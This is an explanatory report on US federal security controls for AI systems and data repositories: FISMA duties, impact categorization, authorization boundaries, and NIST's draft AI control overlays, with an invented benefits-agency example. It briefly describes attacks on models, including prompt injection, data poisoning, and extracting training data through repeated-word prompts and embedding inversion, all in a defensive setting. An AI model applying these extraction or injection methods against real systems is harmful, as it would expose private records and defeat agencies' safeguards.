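# Security controls for AI platforms and data repositories in US federal agencies

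## Who sets the security rules for federal AI systems

US federal agencies run AI models on their own computers, rent others as cloud services, and keep large stores of records that the models learn from or search. Most of the security rules for these models and records are older than the models. Congress, the White House and a few specialist agencies wrote the rules for federal computer systems in general, and they apply to an AI model because it runs on such a system and handles government information.

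An executive order of 29 September 2026 requires agencies to write "Super Intelligence" (SI) instead of "Artificial Intelligence" (AI), though the legal definition is the same (law firm Wiley Rein, *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*, 2026). Existing statutes and earlier documents keep the old term, and Giella found both terms side by side on agency websites (*Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026).

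### What there is to protect

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the government's security standards, is preparing guidance specific to AI. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* project names training and test data, model weights and configuration settings as components to cover. A working assistant also needs documents to search, software to run the model, and text going in and out. An attacker can target any of these parts.

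| Part | What it is | How an attacker can exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The examples from which a model learns | Data poisoning: plant or alter examples so that the resulting model misbehaves |
| Model weights | The learned numbers that make up a trained model | Copy them, and so take the model, or swap in an altered set |
| Vector index | A searchable store of documents converted to numbers, from which an assistant retrieves text | Extract documents that the user has no right to see, or insert a false one |
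| Serving software | The programs that load the weights, take requests and return answers | Use an ordinary software flaw to take over the machine |
| Prompts | The text that people, documents and other programs feed to the model | Prompt injection: place instructions in that text for the model to follow |
| Outputs | The text or commands that the model returns | Coax out confidential data, or get another program to run a harmful command |

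The older rules fit some of these problems better than others. Serving software breaks in the same ways as other software, and a supplier can usually patch it. But there may be no broken code to patch when a data set is poisoned or a prompt is injected, because the software is working as intended.

### The duty on the agency head

Most of the civilian rules rest on the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA), which replaced a similar act of 2002. Its central provision, *Federal agency responsibilities* in the U.S. Code, makes the head of each agency responsible for protecting the agency's information and systems in proportion to the risk and potential harm of someone reading, changing, disrupting or destroying them without permission. This duty also covers information that others collect or keep for the agency, and systems that contractors or other organizations run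 for it. An agency therefore remains responsible for protecting case files that it sends to a company to train a model.

The provision contains no fixed list of safeguards and no mention of AI. It covers both a chatbot that gives out office opening hours and a model trained on tax returns, and the agency has to work out how much protection each needs.

In practice the agency head delegates the job of ensuring compliance to the chief information officer, who appoints a senior security officer whose primary duty is information security. The agency must also run a documented security program, under which it assesses risks periodically, trains staff and contractors, tests the controls on every system in its inventory at least once a year, and keeps a process for fixing any problems found. It must notify Congress within seven days of having a reasonable basis to conclude that a major incident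 has occurred. Each year the agency's inspector general or an outside auditor independently evaluates the whole program.

### Who does what

FISMA divides government-wide security duties between two officials. Under the U.S. Code's *Authority and functions of the Director and the Secretary*, the Director of the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets security policy and oversees compliance. The Secretary of Homeland Security administers that policy on civilian systems through the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

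CISA issues binding operational directives, which are compulsory security orders to civilian agencies. When a known or reasonably suspected threat substantially endangers an agency's security, the Secretary of Homeland Security may also issue an emergency directive requiring any lawful action on a system, including a system that a contractor runs. The directive must use the least intrusive means available and last for the shortest practicable time. Since 2021, Homeland Security has also had express authority to hunt for threats inside federal systems, with or without telling the agency beforehand. The department can install and operate monitoring tools for an agency, or run its security program, only if the agency asks.

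NIST, part of the Department of Commerce, writes the standards and the catalogue of security controls from which agencies choose their safeguards, but it does not enforce their use.

A separate program, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), certifies that cloud services meet set security rules, so each agency doesn't have to examine the same commercial product from scratch. FedRAMP is part of the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's purchasing and property agency.

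An agency can use a FedRAMP-certified service only after one of its senior officials signs an authorization to operate, accepting the risk of running the service for that agency's purposes. Two agencies can reasonably reach different decisions about the same certified AI service, since one may want it for drafting press releases and the other for summarizing medical records.

### Which instrument prevails

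FISMA requires agency heads to comply with mandatory standards, directives and OMB policies, so their ranking matters little in daily work unless two of them conflict. In descending order of legal force, the sources are statutes, executive orders, OMB memoranda, mandatory standards, binding directives and voluntary guidance. OMB memoranda, mandatory standards and binding directives differ less in legal force than this order suggests.

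Only Congress can change a statute, but a president can issue or revoke executive orders alone, as long as the orders stay within the law. For example, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, issued on 2 June 2026, gave Homeland Security 30 days to release binding directives, and other guidance as appropriate, to speed up the defence of civilian systems. Its closing provisions make the whole order subject to existing law and congressional appropriations. Agency staff are more likely to work from the directives that follow such an order than from the order itself.

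OMB memoranda bind agencies, but they can be short-lived, so anyone relying on one has to check first that it is still in force. In May 2026, *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility*, by OMB director Vought (2026), cancelled a 2021 memorandum on recording system activity with immediate effect. Some of the 2021 requirements, such as keeping vast quantities of records with no clear use, had proved unworkable or too expensive for most agencies. Earlier that year, OMB had withdrawn two Biden-era memoranda on secure software development. *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes this as a move away from a standardized, government-wide approach. Some turnover is routine, as when *Fiscal Year 2025 Guidance on Federal Information Security and Privacy Management Requirements*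 (OMB, 2025) replaced the guidance for 2024.

NIST develops the mandatory standards, which take effect when the Secretary of Commerce issues them. The U.S. Code places them above binding directives by requiring Homeland Security to ensure that no directive conflicts with them. OMB can revise or repeal a directive that departs from OMB policies. It must also keep the protections it requires consistent with the standards, so OMB memoranda and the standards have nearly equal rank. Directives and standards are unlikely to conflict openly because they serve different purposes. A directive may give agencies a deadline for fixing a particular flaw, whereas Federal Information Processing Standard 199 (FIPS 199), from 2004, sets a general method for rating harm.

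Guidance ranks lowest, and agencies may ignore it unless a higher-ranking document makes it mandatory. This happens often, so a document's label is not a reliable sign of whether agencies must follow it. NIST's control catalogue, for example, would be optional if FIPS 200, a mandatory standard, did not require agencies to use it. Vought's memorandum likewise requires agencies to follow a technical blueprint that CISA was to write, and to meet deadlines counted from the blueprint's release.

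### Where the civilian rules stop

The U.S. Code's *National security systems* provision places a parallel duty on the head of any agency that operates a national security system, again in proportion to risk and harm. However, different authorities set the rules for these systems.

FISMA defines a national security system as one whose function involves intelligence, national security codes and ciphers, command of military forces, or equipment integral to a weapon. The definition also covers systems critical to the direct fulfilment of a military or intelligence mission, and systems under permanent protection for classified information. Routine business systems, such as payroll and logistics, do not qualify merely because a mission depends on them. The definition clearly covers an AI model that picks targets from satellite images, but probably not one that helps army clerks with leave forms.

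A second exempt group consists of other systems that the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies or their contractors operate, if a breach of the information in them would have a debilitating effect on the organization's mission. For these systems, OMB's main policy powers pass to the Secretary of Defense, whom the administration now calls the Secretary of War, and to the Director of National Intelligence.

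CISA's binding and emergency directives do not apply to either group, nor does its authority to hunt for threats without notice. OMB's security memoranda commonly make the same exclusion, as Vought's memorandum does in a footnote. OMB keeps its general oversight of compliance on national security systems and reports to Congress each year on how well agencies protect their information. As worded, the statute exempts particular systems rather than whole departments, so a minor Defense Department system outside both groups follows the ordinary rules, while a national security system owned by a civilian agency is exempt from them.

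Since June 2026, the rules for national security systems have come from the White House's *National Policy for the Cybersecurity of National Security Systems* (2026), a presidential memorandum that replaced a 1990 directive and a 2022 memorandum. It re-established the Committee on National Security Systems, whose members represent the Department of War, the Director of National Intelligence, OMB and the National Security Agency (NSA). Agencies that own such systems must comply with the committee's directives. The NSA's director, as "National Manager" for these systems, can issue emergency directives, much as the Department of Homeland Security can for civilian systems.

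National security systems must meet or exceed NIST's standards unless the committee provides otherwise, so a military AI system normally starts from the same minimum requirements as a civilian one. OMB, with the NSA's support, oversees compliance for national security systems owned by civilian agencies outside the intelligence community. The memorandum also gave the committee 60 days to set up a working group on how to categorize civilian agencies' systems, which suggests that agencies had not always been sure.

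A separate memorandum, signed a week earlier, covers AI on the national security side. It directs the committee and OMB to issue policy on governing AI in national security systems, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, and it cancels a Biden-era memorandum of October 2024. It also calls for faster adoption and aims to protect AI systems from foreign theft and manipulation, as Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reported.

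### From preparation to monitoring

An agency uses NIST's Risk Management Framework to decide how to meet its general security duty for a particular system. The framework has seven steps: prepare, categorize, select, implement, assess, authorize and monitor. For example, a benefits agency that wants an AI assistant to search case files and draft letters for its staff would apply these steps to the assistant.

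To prepare, before anyone works on the assistant, the agency designates the people who will carry out the framework, a task that NIST (2024) lists as foundational in a quick-start guide. The agency also needs a risk management strategy that states how much risk it will tolerate and how it will assess, respond to and monitor risk.

Next the agency categorizes the system by the harm a failure would cause. Staff rate the potential harm as low, moderate or high for each of confidentiality (who can read the information), integrity (whether anyone can wrongly change it) and availability (whether it is there when people need it). A single high rating makes the whole system high-impact. Case files full of medical details would raise the assistant's confidentiality rating, but its availability rating might stay low because staff can write letters themselves for a day or two.

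The rating determines the baseline, the starting set of controls that NIST assigns to that impact level. In the select step, the agency adjusts this set to fit its own risk assessment. For example, it might add a rule that the assistant retrieves only files the person asking already has permission to open.

Engineers implement the controls and document how they did it. They do not have to build every control from scratch, because the framework's main NIST publication allows a system to inherit controls from elsewhere in the organization. For example, the guards and locks at a data centre protect every server inside. In June 2026 NIST finished revising its guide to system security plans, and the new version favours machine-readable formats so that software can collect the evidence automatically.

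An assessor checks that a control is in place, operates as intended, and produces the desired result. For the retrieval rule, the assessor confirms that the rule exists, that the software applies it to every search, and that a clerk in one office cannot get the assistant to quote another office's files. The last check takes the most work with a language model, because a rephrased question may succeed where the original failed.

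A senior official then weighs the assessors' findings against the expected benefit to the agency and decides whether to authorize the system to operate. Some risk always remains, and the official accepts it on the agency's behalf by signing the authorization.

The agency keeps checking its controls and watching for new risks for as long as the system runs. FISMA requires testing at least once a year, but an AI assistant can change more often than that. If the supplier replaces the underlying model in March, the January tests were run on a model the agency no longer uses, and somebody has to decide which tests to repeat.

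## Where an AI system begins and ends, and how much harm its loss would do

Before an agency can rate a system or accept its risk, someone has to decide which machines, programs and data belong to it. These make up the system's authorization boundary. NIST's *system boundary* glossary entry, whose definition goes back to a 2016 OMB circular, includes every component that an official is to authorize as part of the system and excludes connected systems that are separately authorized.

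The boundary encloses the components that an official authorizes together as one system, wherever they are. A model in a company's data centre hundreds of miles away can be inside the boundary, while the payroll server in the next rack is outside it because another official has authorized that server separately. The boundary is therefore different from the network perimeter, the guarded edge where an agency's network meets the internet. Contracts don't set the boundary either, since one contract may supply a dozen separately authorized systems and one system may depend on five contracts.

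The agency records its decision in the system security plan. NIST expects the plan to cover the assets inside the boundary, the systems connected to them and the data that flows between them.

FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2025) lets a cloud provider replace the traditional boundary with a list of everything likely to handle federal information or affect its security. FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) also requires the provider to document how it uses relevant third-party resources, why it needs them and how it limits the potential harm to agency data. For example, a provider that passes every prompt through another company's content filter should include the filter in that documentation.

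FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026), a preview text from May, assumes that the boundary of an agency's system includes the cloud service it uses. The definition excludes separately authorized systems, but a FedRAMP certification is not an authorization, so it does not put the service outside the boundary. If the agency has already authorized the service separately, perhaps because ten of its systems use it, the service is a connected system outside the boundary of each system that uses it.

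### Rating the harm

NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (FIPS 199, 2004) defines the three impact levels by how severe the effect of a loss would be, and uses the same scale for confidentiality, integrity and availability. The NIST bulletin *Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 199* (Radack, 2004) explains what each level could mean.

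| Level | Adverse effect | The agency's work | Harm to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Limited | Primary functions continue, but noticeably less effectively | Minor |
| Moderate | Serious | Primary functions continue, but significantly less effectively | Significant, without deaths or life-threatening injuries |
| High | Severe or catastrophic | The agency cannot perform at least one primary function | Severe or catastrophic, involving deaths or life-threatening injuries |

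An agency rates each type of information in the system and then takes the maximum twice. For each objective, the system's rating is the highest among all the information types:

system confidentiality = max(confidentiality of type 1, type 2, …)

and likewise for integrity and availability. The overall impact level is then

impact level = max(confidentiality, integrity, availability)

NIST calls this the high water mark. The highest rating overrides the other two because the three objectives depend on each other. For example, an intruder who steals an administrator's password (a loss of confidentiality) can use it to alter records or lock staff out.

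Agencies can start from existing ratings for common types of information. *Guide for Mapping Types of Information and Information Systems to Security Categories* (Stine, Kissel and colleagues, 2008) lists provisional levels for dozens of them, which agencies then adjust to their circumstances. NIST began drafting a revision in 2024, but the old list is evidently still in use, because NIST's *Federal Cybersecurity and Privacy Professionals Forum* (2026) announced it in April as a newly released dataset.

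In the guide's companion volume, NIST adds that ratings generally don't depend on safeguards. A database with excellent backups gets the same availability rating as one with none, because the rating helps agencies decide how good the backups should be. The volume also allows a confidentiality rating of "not applicable" for a type of information, such as text on a public website, but not for a whole system, because every system has settings and passwords that need some protection.

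National security systems follow a separate instruction, CNSS's *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022).

### An invented benefits agency

The following agency and its choices are invented, but the rating rules are real. The agency pays disability and retirement benefits to two million people, and it has built a system with four main parts:

- a store of claims records, which the agency copies every night from an older system that holds the master records
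- a classifier that sorts new claims into routine ones and ones that need a closer look, which staff made by fine-tuning a ready-made model (training it further) on the claims records
- a vector index of case files
- a commercial language model, which the agency reaches through a FedRAMP-certified cloud service

The agency runs the first three on its own servers. When an examiner asks for a draft letter, the software finds relevant passages in the index and sends them to the commercial model along with the request.

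The boundary includes all four parts, as well as the software that joins them and any storage where the provider keeps the agency's prompts. The older claims system and the agency's sign-in service are outside the boundary because each has its own authorization. The computers the provider uses to train its models are also outside, as long as no agency data goes there.

The server on which staff fine-tuned the classifier is easy to overlook, but it held a full copy of the claims records for three weeks, so it needs to be inside this boundary or have its own authorization. NIST (2026), in a January outline of its planned guidance on predictive AI, assumes that the same threat-modelling methods apply whether training takes place inside the boundary, in a separate development group or at a vendor.

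From the cloud provider, the agency inherits these protections for the commercial model:

- guards and locks at the data centre
- background checks on the provider's staff
- patches for the host machines and serving software
- safe disposal of old disks
- protection of the commercial model's weights

The agency still has to decide which examiners get accounts, which passages its software may send, how long the provider may keep prompts (if the service offers a choice) and who reviews the usage logs, because it cannot inherit these decisions from the provider. The three parts on the agency's own servers inherit nothing from the provider.

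FIPS 199 rates information rather than equipment, so the agency rates each part by the information in it.

| Part | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims store | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Classifier | Moderate, but open to dispute | Moderate | Low |
| Vector index | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| Prompts and outputs of the commercial model | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
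| Whole system | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

The ratings for the claims store come straight from Stine and colleagues, who give income, identity and entitlement information a provisional rating of moderate on all three objectives. The availability rating is the least certain. Benefits decisions can usually wait a little, but with a very large database, delays could cause many people financial hardship, and a permanent loss of records might justify a high rating. The agency settles on moderate because the master records are in another system. If this store held them, a high rating would be reasonable, and the whole system would become high-impact even though staff could easily do without the letter-drafting assistant for a day.

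Losing access to the classifier would do little harm because examiners can sort claims by hand. Its integrity matters more, since someone who altered the weights could send thousands of valid claims to the slow queue.

The index needs the same confidentiality as the case files because it usually stores passages of their text. Deleting the text and keeping only the numerical embeddings would not make the index safe. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris et al., 2023) reports that 92% of short passages were reconstructed exactly from their embeddings.

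Splitting the system in two, with the claims store in one and the assistant in the other, would not help here, because both halves would still be moderate-impact. If the store were high-impact, a split might keep the assistant at moderate, but only if an intruder who broke into the assistant could not get from there into the store. NIST tells agencies to consider the sensitivity of every system that an intruder could reach from the one they are rating.

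A single new type of information can change a system's impact level. Suppose the agency indexes files on representative payees, the people who manage benefits for those who cannot manage their own money. Stine and colleagues warn that fraud against these beneficiaries can threaten their lives, which may justify a high integrity rating. The files could therefore make the whole system high-impact.

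The example's moderate level matches NIST's January outline, which assumes AI systems are moderate-impact and builds on the moderate baseline. NIST asked for comments on this assumption and plans to revisit it. An agency still has to rate its own system, and a chatbot that gives out office opening hours may well be low-impact.

### Do weights inherit the level of their training data?

FIPS 199 and its companion guide are older than today's language models and do not settle this. The case for inheritance goes as follows:

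1. Agencies rate information by the harm its disclosure would do, whatever form the information takes.
2. Training can leave passages of the training data in a model's weights, and an outsider can recover them.
3. Anyone who copies the weights therefore obtains some of the training data.
4. On a three-level scale, disclosing that portion would be as harmful as disclosing the whole.
5. The weights therefore need at least the same confidentiality level as the training data.

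The first premise only applies the standard to a new form of storage, and there is good evidence for the second. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini et al., 2021) describes generating large amounts of text with OpenAI's GPT-2 and picking out the passages that looked most like memorized material. More than 600 were word-for-word copies of training data, and some contained private individuals' names and contact details. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr et al., 2023) reports recovering more than 10,000 training passages from ChatGPT for about $200 in queries. Neither attack needed access to the weights, and someone who has the weights can run the same attacks without paying for queries or hitting a usage limit.

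The fourth premise is the weakest. Six hundred passages are a tiny part of the roughly 40 gigabytes of text on which OpenAI trained GPT-2. An agency can also measure how much its model leaks, for example by planting random strings in the training data and testing how readily the finished model reproduces them. If the tests recover nothing, it seems excessive to protect the weights as though they were two million claims files.

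But even a tenth of one percent of the agency's claimants is 2,000 people, and publishing their disability records could well count as serious harm. Tests also measure only what one attack recovered, and a better attack may recover more. ChatGPT seemed to resist extraction until Nasr and colleagues asked it to repeat a single word forever, which eventually made it output training text at about 150 times its normal rate. NIST also quotes its own earlier report on attacks against AI: "the more the attacker knows, the more they can extract". Someone who already has a claimant's name and address may therefore do better than the agency's testers.

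The strength of the objection depends on the kind of model. The agency's classifier returns only a label, and its fine-tuning rewarded sorting files correctly rather than repeating them. An attacker might still work out whether a particular person's record was in the training set, which would reveal that the person had claimed a disability benefit, since everyone in the set has. Even so, good test results could justify a lower rating for this classifier. A lower rating would be much harder to justify for a model the agency had fine-tuned on the same files to write letters.

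The dispute makes little practical difference while the weights stay inside the system. NIST does not have agencies categorize programs separately, because it assumes that the information in a system already determines the worst-case impact. The weights are therefore part of a moderate-impact system whether they count as a program or as information. Their own rating matters when the agency wants to publish them, lend them to a state government or move them to a low-impact test server. The safest approach is to start the weights at the training data's level and lower it only if documented tests support the change. This fits the guide's procedure, in which agencies adjust provisional levels and record their reasons.

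A model inherits only the confidentiality rating of its training data. A model trained entirely on public data may not need to be kept confidential, but if it helps decide who gets paid, its integrity rating has to reflect what would happen if someone tampered with it.

In its January outline, NIST suggests that the impact of data theft may be lower during training, when ordinary IT safeguards may be able to prevent it. But safeguards only make theft less likely. They don't reduce the harm it would do, and the training server holds the complete records. Under the companion guide's rule, the server should be rated at least as high as the claims store.

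### Pooling low-impact data

The maximum rule alone would rate a system low if all its data sets were low-impact, however many it held. NIST therefore tells agencies to consider whether the data sets reveal more together than they do separately, and to raise the system's rating if so. For example, an agency might hold an office directory, a list of parking permits and a log of travel bookings, none of them very sensitive on its own. Together they could show which employees have no desk, park at a police building and fly to the same border town every month.

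The harm depends on what the combined data reveals, and the amount of data is a poor guide to that. A million weather readings, for example, are still harmless together. NIST's *Guide for Mapping Types of Information and Systems to Security Categories* (2024), the working draft of the revision, compares three lists with the same fields, such as name, address and phone number. The lists cover newsletter subscribers, people who have applied for retirement benefits, and undercover law enforcement officers, and the potential harm differs greatly among them.

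Pooling low-impact data sets can create a high-impact system, but only if someone could use the combined data to do severe or catastrophic harm. Data that together identify undercover officers could meet that test, because exposure could get the officers killed. Many pools will reach only moderate impact, and some will stay low. Whichever level it chooses, the agency has to explain its conclusion, and to do that it has to ask what an intruder could learn from the pool that no single data set would reveal.

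AI assistants add to the risk that an intruder will combine information from separate files. NIST warned in 2008 that tools for combining data and drawing inferences were improving rapidly. An intruder then had to find the right files and match them up, but may now need only to ask a question of an assistant that has a vector index over all of them.

Many agency data sets start above the low impact level. Controlled unclassified information is material that is not classified but that law or policy requires agencies to protect. According to the NIST draft, the government's program for this information advises giving it at least moderate confidentiality protection. A data warehouse or other repository that serves several systems takes the highest impact level among those systems.

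### Prompts and outputs

Whether a prompt is an agency record and whether it is inside the boundary are separate questions. Under the Federal Records Act, a record is recorded information that an agency makes or receives in the course of public business and keeps, or should keep, as evidence of its activities or for the value of the data. If an examiner has the commercial model draft a letter refusing a claim, the letter sent is clearly a record. The prompt may be one too, particularly if it shows how the examiner reached the decision. A prompt asking the model to shorten a paragraph probably has little lasting value.

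Whether text is inside the system's boundary depends on where it is held. In the invented agency, a prompt is inside the boundary while it is on the agency's servers or in the cloud service, including in any log the provider keeps there. If an examiner pastes the same case file into a personal account on a consumer chatbot, the text leaves the boundary, but the agency is still responsible for protecting it.

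Whether information counts as a record does not affect its security rating. FIPS 199 applies to all unclassified federal information, as Radack explains, so a throwaway prompt that contains a claimant's Social Security number needs the same confidentiality as the file the number came from. Security and records rules can conflict, because security staff may want the provider to delete prompts at once while records staff may need to keep some of them for years. The agency can satisfy both by saving its own copy of the records inside the boundary before the provider deletes anything.

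### High value assets

Impact levels are too broad to show which systems matter most. Thousands of federal systems may be rated moderate, but a few of them would be a national problem if a foreign intelligence service copied their data. In 2015, the government disclosed the theft of background-investigation records on 21.5 million people from the Office of Personnel Management, which showed how much damage the loss of one repository could do. Agencies now designate such systems and data sets as high value assets and give them more protection than their impact level requires.

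OMB's memorandum M-19-03, from December 2018, sets out three grounds for designating information or an information system as a high value asset. The information may be especially valuable to the government or its adversaries. The agency may be unable to carry out its primary mission on time without the asset. Or the asset may perform a critical function in securing federal civilian agencies as a whole.

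The invented agency should name its claims store on the first ground, because it holds the identities, incomes and disabilities of two million people. The classifier does not meet the second ground as long as examiners can sort claims by hand. That could change without a formal decision. If the agency cuts its sorting staff because the classifier works well, after a few years the agency may no longer be able to pay claims on time without the classifier. A shared AI service that holds sign-in credentials for many agencies would probably meet the third ground.

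An agency that trains a model on a high value data set needs to check whether an attacker could recover a meaningful part of the data from the weights. If so, designating only the data store as high value leaves a partial copy without the extra protection. The simplest solution is to designate the system that contains both the store and the weights. The agency needs to decide separately whether to designate any weights it has moved elsewhere.

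Designating an asset as high value opens it to more outside scrutiny. Under CISA's Binding Operational Directive 18-02, from May 2018, civilian agencies must give the Department of Homeland Security a prioritized list of these assets and let it assess the ones it selects. An agency then has 30 days to fix any major or critical weaknesses the assessors find. If it needs longer, it must submit a plan within those 30 days and report its progress every 30 days until it finishes. These requirements may have changed since 2018, so agencies should check for updates before relying on the deadlines.

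## The control catalogue and its adaptation to AI

An impact level describes how bad a failure could be. Agencies choose controls to address that risk from SP 800-53, NIST's control catalogue. NIST published the fifth revision, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, in 2020 and has since made small updates. The catalogue is meant to cover a wide range of risks, including hostile attacks, human errors, natural disasters and foreign intelligence services. Its more than a thousand entries range from broad ones, such as planning for incidents, to narrow ones, such as automatic voltage controls on a power supply.

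NIST sorts the controls into 20 families, each with a two-letter code. AC stands for access control, so AC-06, least privilege, is the sixth control in that family. Many controls also have enhancements, which add to the basic requirement and are numbered in brackets. For example, SC-07 covers protecting a system's boundary, and its enhancement SC-07(10) covers exfiltration (getting data out of a system without permission).

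### The parts of a control

SI-07, which covers the integrity of software, firmware and information, requires an agency to use tools that detect unauthorized changes to certain items and to take certain actions when it finds such a change. The agency itself specifies the items and actions. NIST calls these organization-defined parameters, and until the agency sets them, an assessor has nothing definite to check.

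The requirement is followed by a discussion, which explains the control without adding duties, and then by lists of related controls, enhancements and references. One enhancement, SI-07(05), requires the system to respond automatically to an unauthorized change, for example by shutting down.

The usual detection tool computes a fingerprint of each file, a short string of characters that changes if anything in the file does. The agency keeps the fingerprint of the approved version and later compares it with the file's current fingerprint. The requirement is the same for an ordinary web server, a set of model weights and a training set, but the agency would fill in the blanks differently for each. The entries below are illustrations.

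| Protected object | Items the agency names | Action after an unauthorized change | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web server | Program files and settings | Restore the approved copy and alert security staff | Flaws already in the approved copy |
| Model weights | The weight file, plus the code and settings that load it | Stop the model and reload the approved weights | Bad behaviour that the model learned in training |
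| Training set | Each batch of records, with its labels | Stop training and compare the batch with the master records | False records that arrived through the normal channel |

Weights suit this control well because they don't change between training runs, so any difference in the fingerprint is suspicious. A training set that grows every night is harder, because a single fingerprint of the whole set would trigger an alarm every morning. The agency has to fingerprint each batch as it arrives.

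SI-07 only detects changes made without permission. If someone files a hundred fraudulent claims on the ordinary form, the records enter the store with permission, and their hashes will match at every later check. An agency worried about data poisoning also needs other controls, such as SR-04 (provenance) and SI-10 (input validation).

### Baselines, tailoring and overlays

No agency applies the whole catalogue to one system. A companion publication, SP 800-53B, contains baselines of roughly 150 controls and enhancements for low-impact systems, 290 for moderate and 370 for high. SI-07 is in the moderate and high baselines, while SI-07(05) is only in the high one.

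The agency then tailors the baseline to its system. It sets the values that the controls leave open, drops controls that don't apply (such as wireless rules for a system with no wireless equipment), and marks the ones it inherits from a data centre or cloud provider. If it can't carry out a control as written, it may substitute another that gives comparable protection. It can also add controls to address risks identified in its risk assessment. It records the reasons for these decisions in the system security plan so an assessor can tell a deliberate omission from an oversight.

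An overlay saves agencies from repeating that work. It lists the controls that matter most for one kind of system, with suggested values for the blanks and added technical advice. It can start from a baseline or be built independently. NIST already has overlays for supply chain risk and for controlled unclassified information, so the method is well established.

Agencies must use the catalogue, but overlays are optional unless OMB or another authority requires them. In its FAQ on the AI project, NIST tells organizations they can use as many or as few of the suggestions as they like.

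### The AI overlay project

NIST began its AI overlay project with a concept paper on 14 August 2025, under the name Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). On 20 October 2026 NIST renamed it Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS) to comply with September's executive order. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes five kinds of work for the overlays to cover:

- adapting and using generative AI, which creates text, images and other content, as in an assistant built on a language model
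- using and fine-tuning predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts from past data, as in credit underwriting
- using a single AI agent, which plans and takes actions with limited human supervision
- using several agents that work together
- developing AI models

The benefits agency would need two of these overlays because its classifier is predictive AI and its letter-drafting assistant is generative AI. NIST plans a distinct set of controls for each type of AI and intends agencies to combine overlays.

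As of early December 2026, NIST does not appear to have published a finished overlay or a full draft of one. The project page, as updated on 20 October, offers the concept paper and an annotated outline for predictive AI, which NIST prepared for a workshop in January 2026. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* publication list has one entry, a taxonomy of attacks. NIST has not published outlines for the generative, agent and developer overlays.

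The schedule has slipped since NIST first aimed to release a public draft for one use case early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In the January outline, NIST planned to release both an introductory volume (NISTIR 8605) and the predictive AI overlay (NISTIR 8605A) in the third quarter of that fiscal year (April to June 2026). It planned three further volumes, one covering both agent use cases, and hoped to finish the series in 2027 if resources allowed.

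Agencies can use the outline's ideas now, at their discretion, but they shouldn't cite it as an overlay in a security plan, because NIST wrote it to collect comments and describes its list of controls as incomplete.

### What the January outline selects

NIST chose the controls by matching the attacks listed in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), and their remedies, to controls in SP 800-53. It then identified which of those controls an agency should already have and tailored the result to two workflows. In the first, a model reads the organization's own sensor data to predict when equipment will fail and orders maintenance. In the second, a model screens job applicants' resumes, which exposes it to text written by strangers. The organization updates both models as results come in.

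The outline works through eleven controls and enhancements in detail.

| Control | In the moderate baseline? | Stage of the model's life | What NIST adds for predictive AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC-06, least privilege | Yes | All | Limit the rights of services, models and pipelines as well as people |
| CM-02, baseline configuration | Yes | Training, maintenance | Record machine-learning software, model settings and data pipelines |
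| CM-04, impact analyses | Yes | All | Examine how a change affects the model's behaviour |
| RA-05, vulnerability scanning | Yes | All | Scan again after significant changes to the model or pipeline |
| SA-11(02), developers' threat modelling | No | Training, deployment | Track weaknesses in the model, data sets and tools |
| SA-15(01), quality metrics | No | Training, deployment | Hold back a model that misses the organization's targets |
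| SA-15(08), reuse of threat information | No | Training, deployment, maintenance | Apply lessons from earlier AI systems |
| SC-05(03), denial-of-service monitoring | No | Deployment, maintenance | Watch for corrupting data, uncontrolled queries and runaway updates |
| SC-07(10), preventing exfiltration | No | Deployment, maintenance | Stop people from extracting the model or its training data by using it |
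| SI-03(08), unauthorized commands | No | All | Check incoming data for commands |
| SI-04(02), real-time monitoring | Yes | All | Look for attempts to poison, mislead or copy the model |

Five of the eleven controls are already in the moderate baseline, and for those NIST mostly explains how to apply a familiar control to unfamiliar components. RA-05 is the only one for which NIST also suggests how to set a value that the catalogue leaves to the agency, in this case how often to scan for vulnerabilities. NIST proposes scanning at deployment, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and at intervals that the organization sets from its own risk assessment. The agency must still choose those intervals, but tying scans to model changes is useful because an agency on a fixed quarterly schedule could otherwise run a retrained model for almost three months before scanning it.

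NIST singles out scanning because AI systems contain parts that an agency's existing tools may not cover, including specialized software libraries that are updated often, temporary computing resources, and model files.

The six additions matter more to an agency that has stopped at the moderate baseline. NIST includes SC-07(10) because information about a model helps an attacker plan a better attack on it. It includes SC-05(03) partly because an organization could disable its own service if a model that updates itself gets stuck in an uncontrolled loop. For SI-03(08), NIST compares commands hidden in incoming data to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. It wants agencies to catch hidden commands even when they can't run, because a failed attempt may still teach the attacker something.

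That comparison works for a model that takes in tables of numbers, but it will be much less helpful for the generative overlay. A filter can recognize database commands by their strict grammar, but a prompt injection can be an ordinary English sentence.

None of the eleven entries changes a control's requirement, although NIST's template allows for this. NIST proposes 48 more controls and enhancements without giving reasons for each. They include input checks, output filters, penetration testing, protection of stored data, provenance, and differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much a result can reveal about any one person. NIST also asks readers to suggest controls that SP 800-53 lacks.

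The overlay is short because NIST assumes the moderate baseline is already in place, but this makes borrowing from it risky for a low-impact system. For example, SA-11(02) builds on SA-11, the basic control on developer testing, which the low baseline omits. An agency that copied only the enhancement would analyze threats in detail but might not do ordinary testing. For a high-impact system, some of the proposed additions are redundant because its baseline already contains them.

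### Five controls at the benefits agency

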